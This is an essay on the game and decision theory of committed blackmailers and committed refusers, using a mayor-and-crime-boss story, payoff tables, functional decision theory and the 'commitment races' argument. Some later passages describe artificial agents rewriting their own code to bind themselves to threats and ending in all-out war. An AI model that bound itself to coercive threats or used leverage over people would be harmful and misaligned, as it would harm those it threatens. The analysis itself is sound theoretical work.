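# Committed threateners against committed refusers: does either side have priority?

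## What are a committed threatener and a committed refuser?

In game theory, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the threatener. Blackmail usually works this way, and so does much of nuclear deterrence. Because the harm is bad for both sides, each can gain by making itself unable to yield. A committed threatener can no longer back down, which makes it more alarming, and a committed refuser can no longer give in, which makes it hardly worth threatening. Strategists have understood both moves since the 1950s. There is much less agreement about what happens when the two meet, and whether either side then has the better claim to prevail. Decision theorists, who study how a single agent should choose, now work on this question, as do game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose.

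Suppose that a newly elected mayor has dark secrets and that many people plan to blackmail her. In her world nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, so she has a hypnotist implant one, on a livestream, that she will never give in to blackmail. The would-be blackmailers see that no demand can succeed, and they drop their plans. Every new mayor after her does the same. Some years later, the local crime boss has damaging information about a candidate who is about to win. She isn't worried, because she plans to see the hypnotist on her first day in office. On election night she receives a video of a hypnotist implanting in the boss the suggestion that he will blackmail the new mayor even if she has had the anti-blackmail hypnosis.

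If she keeps her appointment, two people who cannot back down will meet. The table gives their payoffs, with the boss's first and the mayor's second. "Blackmails" includes publishing the secrets if she refuses.

| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Boss blackmails | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |
| Boss does not blackmail | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values. The boss likes payment best and would rather do nothing than publish for no gain. The mayor would rather be left alone than pay, and would much rather pay than have her secrets published.

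### Threats and commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) defines a threat as an assertion that one will do, if something happens, what one would plainly prefer not to do once it has happened. He suggests the word "warning" for a statement of what one would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and one who says he will shoot is making a threat. The philosopher Derek Parfit draws a similar distinction. The boss is making a threat, since publishing would leave him 1 worse off. If a newspaper had offered him money for the story, he would only be warning the mayor, and her resolve not to pay would give him no reason to keep quiet.

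Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, describes a "built-in implausibility" in threats: they are hard to believe because carrying them out would usually harm the threatener, and even be irrational. The threatener can get around this by binding himself irrevocably or by staking something he would lose if he backed down. He can also leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do in his place, or he can be irrational or seem so. Binding oneself matters most for the mayor.

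A commitment binds a person's own future action in a way that the person cannot later undo. Schelling's example is a buyer haggling over a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Everyone knows he would pay up to that price, so nobody would believe him if he said he wouldn't go above $16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then rather walk away than pay $17,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling points out, however, that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Because the bet can be undone this way, it is not quite a commitment.

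The commitment also has to be visible. *Strategic moves and commitment* uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who removes his steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver cannot see that he has done so. This is why the mayor's case includes the livestream and the video.

Real commitments vary in strength. Schelling treats a commitment as a penalty that someone visibly and irreversibly attaches to every action except the one promised. The penalty works only if it is big enough. With the payoffs in the table, a boss who faces a refusal needs a penalty of just over 1 to make publishing better for him than letting the matter drop. If the boss is certain to publish, the mayor needs a penalty of more than 90 to make refusing better for her than paying. Hypnosis acts as an unlimited penalty on both sides, so this difference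 doesn't affect the story, though it could matter a good deal to a real mayor staking her reputation.

### Two kinds of threatener and two kinds of refuser

The mayor announces a policy on her livestream, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, including situations that never arise. Game theorists use the word "strategy" for nearly the same thing. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the mathematician John von Neumann defined strategies as plans of action for all the contingencies a player can observe. The part about situations that never arise is important. Nobody threatened the early mayors in the story, so they never refused anybody, and they were safe because of what they would have done if threatened.

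Threateners have policies too. A responsive threatener threatens only the targets he expects to give in. An unconditional threatener has bound himself to threaten, and to carry out the harm if the target refuses, whatever the target's policy is. Carrying out the harm after a refusal is called execution. A responsive threatener may also have committed to execution, so the two differ in whom they threaten. Schelling distinguishes binding oneself to an action from binding oneself to a reaction. The boss's hypnosis does both, since he will make the demand whatever happens and will publish if the mayor refuses. The blackmailers whom the livestream deterred were responsive, even if they would have carried out their threats after a refusal.

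An always-refuser is a target who refuses every threat, including those of unconditional threateners. The hypnosis turns mayors into always-refusers. A discriminating refuser refuses responsive threateners but gives in to unconditional ones. The new mayor is a discriminating refuser if she watches the video, cancels her appointment and pays the boss, but would still refuse any blackmailer who had picked her out as likely to pay. This policy protects her from everyone except the person who sent the video.

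### Doing without the hypnotist

Whether someone needs hypnosis to commit depends on how they make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each action only by its direct and indirect effects and treats everything else as fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes this as the academic standard. If a mayor who follows this theory has already received a threat and is sure it will be carried out unless she pays, she treats the threat as fixed. She would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays.

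Logical decision theory is a family of theories (functional, timeless and updateless decision theory) under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the boss predicts the mayor by working through her reasoning, then her reasoning determines both his prediction and her act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish material incriminating both herself and her victim, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer predicts people perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

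So she is still a responsive threatener, even though she has made execution automatic. A causal agent who finds the program running pays the $1,000, and the blackmailer started the program because she could foresee this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such an agent would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse. An agent who follows functional decision theory reasons that it will almost certainly get the letter if its procedure outputs "pay" on receiving it, and almost certainly won't if its procedure outputs "refuse". It therefore refuses, and the blackmailer leaves it alone.

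Agents of this sort are updateless, at least in cases like this one: they choose the policy that looked best before the present observation and follow it afterward, even when the observation is a blackmail letter. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that someone who is already facing the blackmailer cannot choose not to face him, and ought to pay. Whether or not Schwarz is right, if such agents exist, an agent's way of reasoning can itself be a commitment. The mayor doesn't need a hypnotist if she reliably reasons like this and the boss can tell that she does, and the boss doesn't need one either if he can reason in a similar way.

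### Two equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given the other's strategy. The mayor's table has two equilibria in which neither side acts at random.

In one stable cell, the boss blackmails the mayor and she gives in. She would fall from −10 to −100 if she switched to refusing, and he would fall from 20 to 0 if he switched to leaving her alone. In the other, the mayor would refuse and the boss makes no threat. He would fall from 0 to −1 by blackmailing her, and she would gain nothing by becoming a payer, since nobody is asking her to pay. The remaining two cells are unstable because the boss would gain by dropping his threat against a refuser or by threatening a payer he had left alone.

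Both equilibria are consistent predictions, which Myerson sees as a problem. When a game has a single equilibrium, it is the only prediction that everyone could share and still want to act on. When a game has several, the mathematics of equilibrium does not determine which one people play, and that may depend on custom, history or some accident that catches everyone's attention. For the boss and the mayor, the difference between the two equilibria is worth 20 points to one and 10 to the other.

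### When at most one side can commit

In the table, publication follows automatically from a refusal, which leaves out the boss's decision to publish. Suppose instead that the boss first chooses whether to threaten, the mayor responds to any threat, and the boss decides whether to publish if the mayor refuses. The table gives no payoffs for a threat that the boss makes and then drops. The natural assumption is 0 for both, as if nothing had happened.

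If neither side can commit, we can find the outcome by working backwards from the last move. After a refusal, the boss gets −1 by publishing and 0 by letting it go, so he lets it go. The mayor can predict this, and she loses nothing by refusing and 10 by paying, so she refuses. The boss therefore gains nothing by threatening. Game theorists call this kind of outcome subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan is still the best one from every point the game could reach. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) also find, in their model of extortion, that without a binding commitment a threat cannot extract money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off.

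People do carry out costly threats, and one explanation is that anger serves as a commitment. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a game in which player 1 can share a sum of money, keeping $7 and giving player 2 $13, or grab. If she grabs, player 2 can accept $3 and let her have $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If they care only about money, player 2 accepts and player 1 grabs, regardless of any message sent beforehand.

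Dufwenberg and colleagues add a term for frustration. Someone who expected $13 and can now get $3 at best has a frustration of 10, and that person's satisfaction falls by 10 times the other player's winnings times a number θ for proneness to anger. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth 0, so player 2 punishes if θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. A threat matters in this model because it can lead both players to expect sharing, and that expectation makes a grab infuriating. In their experiments, threats deterred grabbing and led to more costly punishment. Schwarz similarly suggests that a target who is proud enough to prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer over submitting will refuse without any new decision theory, because that person wants to refuse.

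Suppose next that only the boss can commit. He binds himself, where the mayor can see it, to publish if she refuses. She now gets −10 if she pays and −100 if she refuses, so she pays. He collects 20 and never has to publish. Schelling describes this pattern when he remarks that the more certain a threatener is to carry out his threat after a refusal, the less likely he is to have to. In this version, the boss doesn't also need to commit to making the demand, since he clearly gains by making it.

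If only the mayor can commit, she binds herself to refuse and the boss makes no threat. An empty threat would gain him nothing, so he is better off not making one if it takes any effort. But her commitment adds nothing against a boss who cannot bind himself to publish, because she would have refused him anyway. It helps when the threat is carried out automatically after a refusal, as in the original table or with the program in Mechanical Blackmail, and the threatener can still choose whether to make the threat. In that case, the mayor loses nothing if she has visibly bound herself to refuse, but would lose 10 if she could not bind herself. Schelling accordingly counts a prior commitment among the target's best defences, though he notes that both sides lose if the threatener fails to understand it and commits himself to the threat anyway.

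### When both can commit

If both sides can commit, the boss can become an unconditional threatener or remain a responsive one, and the mayor can be an always-refuser or a discriminating refuser. She could also pay everyone who asks, but that only invites more demands. An unconditional threatener who meets a discriminating refuser gets paid. If he meets an always-refuser, she refuses his demand and he publishes. A responsive threatener expects both kinds of refuser to refuse, so he leaves them alone.

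| | Discriminating refuser | Always-refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional threatener | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |
| Responsive threatener | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Moving from actions to policies changes the labels but not the game. The payoffs are the same as in the first table, with the same two equilibria and the same bad cell where both sides have bound themselves. Each side would like the other to take its policy as given. If the boss does so, he has reason to be responsive, because the mayor is an always-refuser, and if the mayor does so, she has reason to discriminate, because the boss is unconditional. The payoffs alone do not determine whether whoever gets to the hypnotist first wins, as the election-night video seems to suggest, or whether one of the two policies is more reasonable to hold whatever the order.

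## Why think that every reason to refuse is also a reason to threaten?

The boss and the mayor each gain when the other treats their policy as fixed, so some writers on decision theory have concluded that the two sides are, at least at first sight, in the same position.

1. A target gains from a policy that ignores the threatener's policy, because a threatener who adapts to it has no use for a threat.
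2. A threatener gains from a policy that ignores the target's policy, because a target who adapts to it pays.
3. Both gains have the same source: one side stays fixed and the other adapts.
4. So if this source of gain is a good reason to commit to refusing, it is also a good reason to commit to threatening.
5. If both sides act on the reason, neither adapts. The boss threatens, the mayor refuses, and he publishes.

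According to the argument, a defence of refusing needs more than the observation that refusing works on anyone who adapts to it, because threatening also works on anyone who adapts to it. This doesn't imply that the mayor should pay or that the boss will win.

### How its proponents put it

James Faville, an independent researcher who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, states the argument in nearly this form. He was replying to a suggestion that updateless agents with the right rule for refusing have little to fear from threats. In his view, the target and the threatener face a "prima facie symmetric decision problem", one that looks symmetric until shown otherwise. Each must choose between a strategy that depends on the other's strategy and one that doesn't. Refusing all threats, whatever the reason behind them, doesn't depend on the other side's strategy, and neither does threatening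 every target who would do better to pay, whatever that target's policy on refusing. Faville's example of a dependent strategy is to refuse more often when the threatener accurately predicted the target and used the prediction to decide whether to threaten. The discriminating refuser in the mayor's case is an extreme version. Faville allows that there may be symmetry breakers, facts about threats that favour one side's commitment over the other's, and he thinks each side may have some.

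Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, treats threats and refusals as examples of one phenomenon. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it threatens anyone who might capitulate and won't retaliate. It is also a coward, because it adapts to whatever incentives others have set up. When two such agents meet, each wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt. Kokotajlo finds this in chicken, in the division of a pie, and in threats, where the threatener can extract concessions "unless the would-be victim credibly commits to not give in first". He has since explained that he framed the problem so broadly because agents have the same incentive to commit before thinking about what others will do, whether they want to exploit others or to make themselves harder to exploit.

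In one of Kokotajlo's examples, it is hard to say which side is the threatener and which is the refuser. Two artificial agents modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Each is a refuser by its own standard and a threatener by the other's, so advice that favoured refusers in general would encourage both to keep fighting.

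### Will the other side adapt?

The mayor can't be very confident that a threatener would adapt to a firm refusal. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023) makes a similar point about bargaining. It considers the advice to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if the other party chooses its policy as a best response to yours. But you deliberately avoid choosing your policy as a response to theirs, so that they can't exploit you, and you can't be very confident that they won't reason similarly. DiGiovanni accepts that they might not, but objects that holding firm solves the whole problem only if everyone else adapts.

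DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents would all arrive at the same policy. If they did, a refuser could count on meeting threateners who had reasoned their way to restraint. But two agents can endorse the same decision theory and still model a problem differently, find different evidence about other agents important, and take different shortcuts. What works in bargaining also depends on the opponent, and agents with different histories may have learned from different opponents. So even if the boss follows functional decision theory, as the mayor does, his decision procedure may not be close to hers, in which case she can infer little from her own refusal about whether he will hold back.

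Updatelessness doesn't help the mayor either. An updateless mayor won't let the election-night video change her policy, because responding to such videos invites people to send them, and an updateless boss won't let the livestream change his policy for a parallel reason. According to DiGiovanni, two agents who both refuse to condition on each other's demands are in effect playing a simultaneous game of chicken. Each has reason to hold firm to the extent that it expected beforehand that the other would give way, and they didn't necessarily begin with the same expectations.

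Publishing the secrets at a loss does not show that the boss was foolish to commit unconditionally to his threat. A strategy is best ex post if it turns out better than the alternatives, and best ex ante if it looked better given what the agent knew when choosing it. The boss's commitment can be a good gamble ex ante even though publishing leaves him 1 worse off ex post. The mayor's commitment to refuse needs the same defense, because if she refuses and the boss publishes, she ends up 90 worse off than if she had paid. If a bad result in that case were enough to show that his commitment was foolish, it would show the same of hers.

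### Five pairs of programs

Words like "blackmail" and "refuse" can make us sympathize with one side, so it helps to replace the boss and the mayor with two computer programs that each output 0 or 1. For the boss's program, 1 means he blackmails the mayor and 0 means he doesn't. For the mayor's program, 1 means she gives in to blackmail and 0 means she doesn't. A committed agent is just a program whose output doesn't depend on the other program. Five pairings of programs cover the mayor's story and its main variations.

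| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if the mayor would answer 1 with 1; otherwise output 0 | If the boss runs exactly that program, output 0; other cases left open | Both output 0: no threat |
| Output 1 | Left open | Undetermined |
| Output 1 | If the boss runs the conditional program from the top row, output 0; otherwise output 1 | Both output 1: threat and payment |
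| Output 1 | Output 0 | Boss 1, mayor 0: threat, refusal and publication |
| Run the mayor's program; output 1 if it answers 1 with 1, otherwise 0 | Run the boss's program; output 0 if it answers 0 with 0, otherwise 1 | Neither program ever halts |

The top row shows the situation of the early mayors. The boss is a responsive threatener, and the mayor recognises his program and refuses, so the boss has no reason to threaten. She avoids circularity by comparing his code with a known text instead of running it.

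The election-night video is the case where the boss's program is simply "output 1". The story ends before the new mayor decides what to do, so her program and the result are left open. The apparent paradox, that the boss has found an answer to a policy of never giving in, arises only because we haven't specified what the mayor's program does when it meets a fixed 1. It outputs 1 if she is a discriminating refuser and 0 if she is an always-refuser.

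In the bottom row, each program runs the other to find out what it would do. The boss's program starts the mayor's, which starts the boss's again, and so on, so neither outputs anything. Real agents would presumably notice the waste and stop somewhere, but the code as written doesn't specify where.

### What swapping the roles proves

A program is firm if it does what its owner would like to be known for, which means outputting 1 for the boss and 0 for the mayor. It is yielding if it does the opposite. We can now swap the two roles throughout the table while keeping the pattern of firmness and yielding.

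A discriminating refuser pays the fixed boss. After the exchange, the mayor is always firm and the boss is firm only against a mayor whose own firmness depends on his response, so he yields to the fixed mayor and makes no threat. The top row, where the mayor did well by recognising a conditional boss and standing firm, also reverses. The boss now recognises a mayor who refuses only when refusing would make him back down, and he threatens her successfully. The pairing of two fixed programs stays the same under the exchange, as does the pairing of two programs that never halt.

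Commitment as such favours neither role. If we could prove, from the structure of the programs alone, that a target with a fixed policy of refusing always escapes blackmail, we could swap the roles and prove that a threatener with a fixed policy of threatening always gets paid. These conclusions contradict each other when the two fixed programs meet, so no such proof exists.

I think this part of the symmetry argument is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to.

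The table includes no payoffs, so nothing in it makes either owner prefer a 0 to a 1, or makes a meeting of two fixed programs worse for one owner than for the other. The exchange also assumes that both sides are equally able to read each other's code and fix their own output. Any argument that one side has the better case for committing must therefore draw on something the table omits, most obviously the payoffs.

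### How the mayor's case differs from chicken

Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both use chicken as a model for such clashes. The comparison fits in one respect, since each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if both stand firm. But chicken is fully symmetric, unlike the mayor's case. The table below compares typical payoffs for a driver in chicken with those of the boss and the mayor. A driver stands firm by going straight and yields by swerving.

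| | Either driver | Boss | Mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, and the other yields | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Both yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yields, and the other is firm | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Both firm | −100 | −1 | −100 |

The difference between the boss's −1 and the mayor's −100 means little, because each column has its own scale. Multiplying all the boss's payoffs by 100 would change none of his choices. Ties, however, survive any rescaling. A driver has no ties, since each result in the column is strictly better than the one below it. The boss is indifferent between the two cases in which he makes no threat, and the mayor is indifferent between her policies of paying and refusing when she receives no threat.

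This matters because firmness can sometimes bring a gain without influencing the other side. A driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other driver swerves, even if the other would have swerved anyway. Similarly, the boss gets 20 from anyone who happens to be a payer. But the mayor gains from being a refuser only if that is why the boss leaves her alone.

Suppose that neither side's choice can influence the other's. A driver should go straight if the chance that the other will swerve is above 99/104, or about 95%. The boss should threaten if the chance that the mayor will pay is above 1/21, or about 5%. The mayor has no such threshold. If the boss will blackmail her with probability *q* whatever her policy, refusing leaves her 90*q* worse off on average than paying. Paying is therefore never worse than refusing, and is better whenever *q* is above zero, which game theorists call weak dominance.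 Neither of a driver's options weakly dominates the other.

If the mayor's policy influences whether she is blackmailed, she can have a reason to refuse, but the influence has to be large. Suppose she would be blackmailed with probability *q* if her policy were to pay, and with probability *r* if it were to refuse. Paying costs her 10*q* on average and refusing costs her 100*r*, so refusing is better only if *r* is less than a tenth of *q*. Her commitment therefore has to deter more than nine in ten of the threats she would face if she paid. The boss gains from committing to threaten if more than one mayor in 21 gives in.

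The fourth step of the symmetry argument needs care, because the two sides have the same kind of reason to commit but the reasons needn't be equally strong. How strong they are depends on the story. If publishing the secrets would send the boss to prison, a loss to him of 200 instead of 1, threatening would be worthwhile only if his chance of being paid were above 10/11, or about 91%. Some proposed symmetry breakers are arguments about losses of this sort. The mayor's tie remains even with the larger loss, because someone whom nobody threatens has nothing to refuse.

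The tie also makes an even-handed compromise harder to find. Two drivers who see that the game favours neither of them can both swerve, and each gets 0, which is worse than winning but better than losing. If the boss and the mayor both yield, he doesn't blackmail her, although she would have paid. Each gets 0, which is her best result but no better for him than losing. They could split the difference by having him blackmail her half the time and her pay whenever he does, for an average of 10 to him and −5 to her. That is halfway between the two equilibria, but the mayor still gets nothing for her money except being left alone.

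## Does the side that commits first win?

A natural way to choose between the mayor's two equilibria is to ask who commits first. The other side then has to take that commitment as given and respond as best it can. On this view, the new mayor's mistake was waiting until her first day in office to see the hypnotist.

### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong's post *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model of blackmail that Eliezer Yudkowsky had presented at a small workshop on decision theory. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and can demand money to keep it quiet. Exposure would lower each of their payoffs by 100, and a payment would move 10 from her to him. Payoff pairs list the Baron's payoff first.

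| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The Baron chooses one of four tactics. A tactic fixes whether he reveals or stays silent in response to each of the two things she might do.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
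| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron and the Countess each have to predict the other, which seems to lead to an endless regress. The Baron avoids it by assuming that the Countess would know whichever tactic he adopted, and working out her best reply to each one. Blackmail is the only tactic that gets him more than 0, so he adopts it and she pays. He never has to reveal anything, so it makes no difference how much revealing would hurt him. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also vow to burn down his own palace if she refused, and the result would be the same.

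All this depends on an unequal setup. The Baron's tactics can depend on what the Countess does, while she can only pay or not pay. She treats his tactic as a fact she cannot influence, and he knows this. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

Two agents cannot hold this position over each other. The Baron chooses a tactic by considering how the Countess would respond to each one. For her to hold the same position over him, he would have to take her tactic as settled and respond to it, which he can't do while choosing his own tactic for its effect on hers. Armstrong admits that he has simplified the argument. For example, the Countess may speculate about what else the Baron might do, as long as both of them know that her speculations will never change her decision.

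The model explains why a Baron in this position gets paid, but not how he got there. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that only a Countess designed in a particular way is open to blackmail, and that she could instead refuse to pay no matter what the Baron does. Armstrong replied that a Countess who could stop treating the Baron's tactic as fixed was never treating it as fixed. The two claims are compatible because Armstrong was describing what happens to a given Countess, while Yudkowsky was asking what sort of Countess to be. Another reader thought "epistemic" was the wrong word. The Baron and the Countess have exchanged source code, so she knows as much about him as he does about her, and she loses because of how she decides.

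### What "first" means

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* also argued about timing. One held that "who precommits first wins". Once the Baron has bound himself, a vow by the Countess is worthless, because she already expects him to carry out the threat. Her vow helps only if he learns of it before he threatens her.

Another reader answered that neither side commits first when the agents run on source code. Each agent's code determines from the outset what it will do in every situation, including how it will respond to news of someone else's commitment. So an agent that seems to be making a commitment is only finding out, or showing others, what its code already implied. A third reader objected that agents can rewrite their code, so they can make real commitments at particular times. The reply was that the other side can still respond to the original code, since that code determined the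 rewrite.

By the end of the exchange, the claim about going first had narrowed to when the other party learned of the commitment and whether that party would then make an exception for it. This is more useful than the original claim because it is about which decision depends on the other, rather than which came earlier. If the boss works out what the mayor would do and decides accordingly, his decision depends on hers. If hers doesn't depend on his in the same way, she is first, regardless of who acted earlier. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer starts her program before the victim has done anything, but only if she predicts that he will pay, so his policy comes first. Kokotajlo uses "first" in this sense in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents learn about one another, each on its own timeline, and at any point a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about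 so far.

The order in which policies depend on each other can be the reverse of the order in which people act. The Baron acts last, after seeing whether the Countess pays, but his policy comes first because she bases hers on it.

There may also be no first side, as in two of the five pairs of programs considered earlier. In one pair, the programs run each other, so each depends on the other. In the second, both programs have fixed outputs, so neither depends on the other. If "first" means "the side the other adapts to", the first side wins almost by definition, and the hard part is saying which side will adapt.

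The election-night video illustrates the difficulty. The boss committed some days before the mayor did. But he had himself hypnotised in that particular way because he knew what new mayors do on their first day in office, so his commitment was a response to their policy. That doesn't settle whether she should hold out against him, which depends on what he would have done if he had expected her to.

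### When the order is given

Game theorists have studied cases in which it is clear who commits first. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) assume that players commit one after another, that everyone sees each commitment, and that nobody can break one. A player can commit unconditionally to a single action, or conditionally to a rule that sets the player's action according to what the players who commit later do.

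Committing first can be a serious disadvantage when commitments are unconditional. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent can pick the move that beats the one the first player committed to. If commitments can be conditional, the first player can instead promise to answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with conditional commitments, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second.

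If the mayor commits first, she can aim for any result she could expect from committing second. She promises to do her part if the boss does his, and otherwise to do whatever would hurt him most. This fails only if the boss has an action that is better for him than that result whatever she does. But then he would have committed to that action when he went first, so she could not have expected that result from committing second.

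The same paper gives a method for finding a player's best conditional commitment. The player picks the result he likes best and checks whether threatening his harshest response to any other behaviour would make the opponent go along. If it wouldn't, he tries the next best result. If the boss commits first, he can get paid by threatening to publish if the mayor refuses. If the mayor commits first, she can avoid being blackmailed by committing to refuse. Whoever commits first gets their best result in the table, and neither needs a conditional commitment to do so, because "blackmail her regardless" and "refuse regardless" work just as well.

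The boss's video, however, concerned what he would do if the mayor *committed* to refusing. To capture that, a model has to let commitments depend on other commitments. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) does this for smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that anyone can read and that run automatically. In its model, a player who signs a contract removes some of his own future options from the tree of possible moves. A single contract gives the Stackelberg model, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as possible. If both players have contracts, the first player can specify a different response to each contract that the second might sign.

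Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call such commitments absolute. Their introductory example is the sealed letter in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But suppose the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, and its spies will certainly read the letter. Ordering retaliation would then provoke an attack, while forbidding it would leave the country exposed. A prime minister who could commit before the enemy would reverse the positions by declaring that Britain will strike first unless its enemies renounce retaliation.

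We can apply the same model to the version of the mayor's story in which the boss decides whether to threaten, she responds, and he then decides whether to publish.

| Who can commit, in order | Result (boss, mayor) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 |
| Boss, then mayor | 20, −10 |
| Mayor, then boss | 0, 0 |

If the boss signs first, he commits to making the threat and to carrying it out if the mayor refuses, whatever she signs. Her best reply is to stay free to pay. If she signs first, she commits to not paying, whatever he signs, and no contract can then earn him more than 0. So the boss gains something new by going first, while the mayor only keeps what she would have had if neither could commit.

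The order of commitment also matters outside blackmail. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until delivery. In one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute a delivery that arrived, which loses the buyer a deposit, while a buyer who commits first doesn't change the outcome. The other scheme gives the same result in either order. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which several sellers offer the same item. The first to commit can promise to undercut any rival who won't charge even more, and so can sell at the item's full value to the buyer.

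### Third parties

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. By this argument, having the first contract is no worse than having none, but with three players, going first can be worse than going later. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a game in which two players want exactly the same things and the third wants something else. One of the two allies is badly placed to make threats. If he commits first, he gets a payoff of 1, but if his ally commits first and he commits last, both get 2. A mayor with a powerful friend might likewise do better to let the friend go first.

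In Armstrong's example, the Countess's brother, the Archduke, is such a friend. He announces that he will shoot the Baron if the Baron blackmails her, and this protects her if the Archduke has the superior vantage over the Baron.

But the protector has to commit early. An example in Landis and Schwartzbach has abstract payoffs, but they fit a case where the boss can hand the mayor's secrets to a newspaper editor, who may run the story on the front page or bury it. The boss would most like to be paid, and would rather do nothing than hand over the secrets. The mayor prefers a buried story to paying, and paying to a front-page story. The editor would prefer no blackmail, but given a story would rather run it on the front page than bury it, and likes a secret payment least.

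If the editor commits first, she can vow to bury anything that the boss supplies as a punishment. The mayor then has no reason to pay, so the boss leaves the mayor alone. If the editor commits last, the boss and the mayor have already committed, so she knows whether she will have to keep any vow she makes. She wouldn't vow to bury a story that she was about to receive. The mayor foresees this and pays.

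In all these models, a player who commits later sees the earlier commitments and believes them. This is why the secrets stay out of the newspapers when the boss and the mayor commit in a known order. Harrenstein and colleagues explicitly leave open how the order is set. Without a known order, both sides have a reason to commit quickly.

### Why agents might race to commit

In Kokotajlo's argument, every agent wants to think for longer before binding itself, because it might learn something that would change its mind. But it might also learn of other agents' commitments, and if it is a consequentialist in his sense, it will give way to them. Other agents who are studying it can adapt only to commitments it has already made. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit earlier than would be wise if it were alone. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns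 deciding whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both would gain by letting the pot grow for a long time, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive to commit without checking can be. Suppose the boss thinks there is an even chance that the mayor has already bound herself to refuse. If he binds himself without checking, he gets 20 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 9.5. If he checks first, he avoids the −1, but a mayor who is not yet bound may bind herself while he checks. If the chance of that is *s*, he averages 10(1 − *s*) by checking, so he does better to commit without checking whenever *s* is above 5%.

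The mayor has much more to lose by haste. If there is an even chance that the boss is already bound, she loses 50 on average by committing blindly to refuse. If she checks first, and pays if she has to, she loses 10 at most. Haste can make sense for her only if she puts the chance that he is already bound below 10%. The boss would be in nearly the same position if publishing meant prison and a loss of 200, since the chance that she was already bound would then have to be below 1/11, or about 9%. These calculations take the chance that the other side has rushed to commit as fixed. If both sides reason this way and decide to hurry, they both end up bound, which is the outcome neither wanted.

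Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make bad commitments, because the race to commit first pushes them to choose before they have had time to become wise. An agent that will later be far more capable than any person may already have bound itself to something foolish. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Luckily, she had no way to bind herself to the threat. He expects artificial agents to have ways to bind themselves, because they can alter their own code and may be able to show it to others. This is one reason he doubts that we can infer much about artificial agents from the rarity of ruinous threats among people today.

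An agent can't escape the commitment race by becoming updateless. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, based on what the agent believes at that moment. An agent that does this early is stuck with ignorant beliefs, while one that does it late has to reckon with the commitments it already knows about. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

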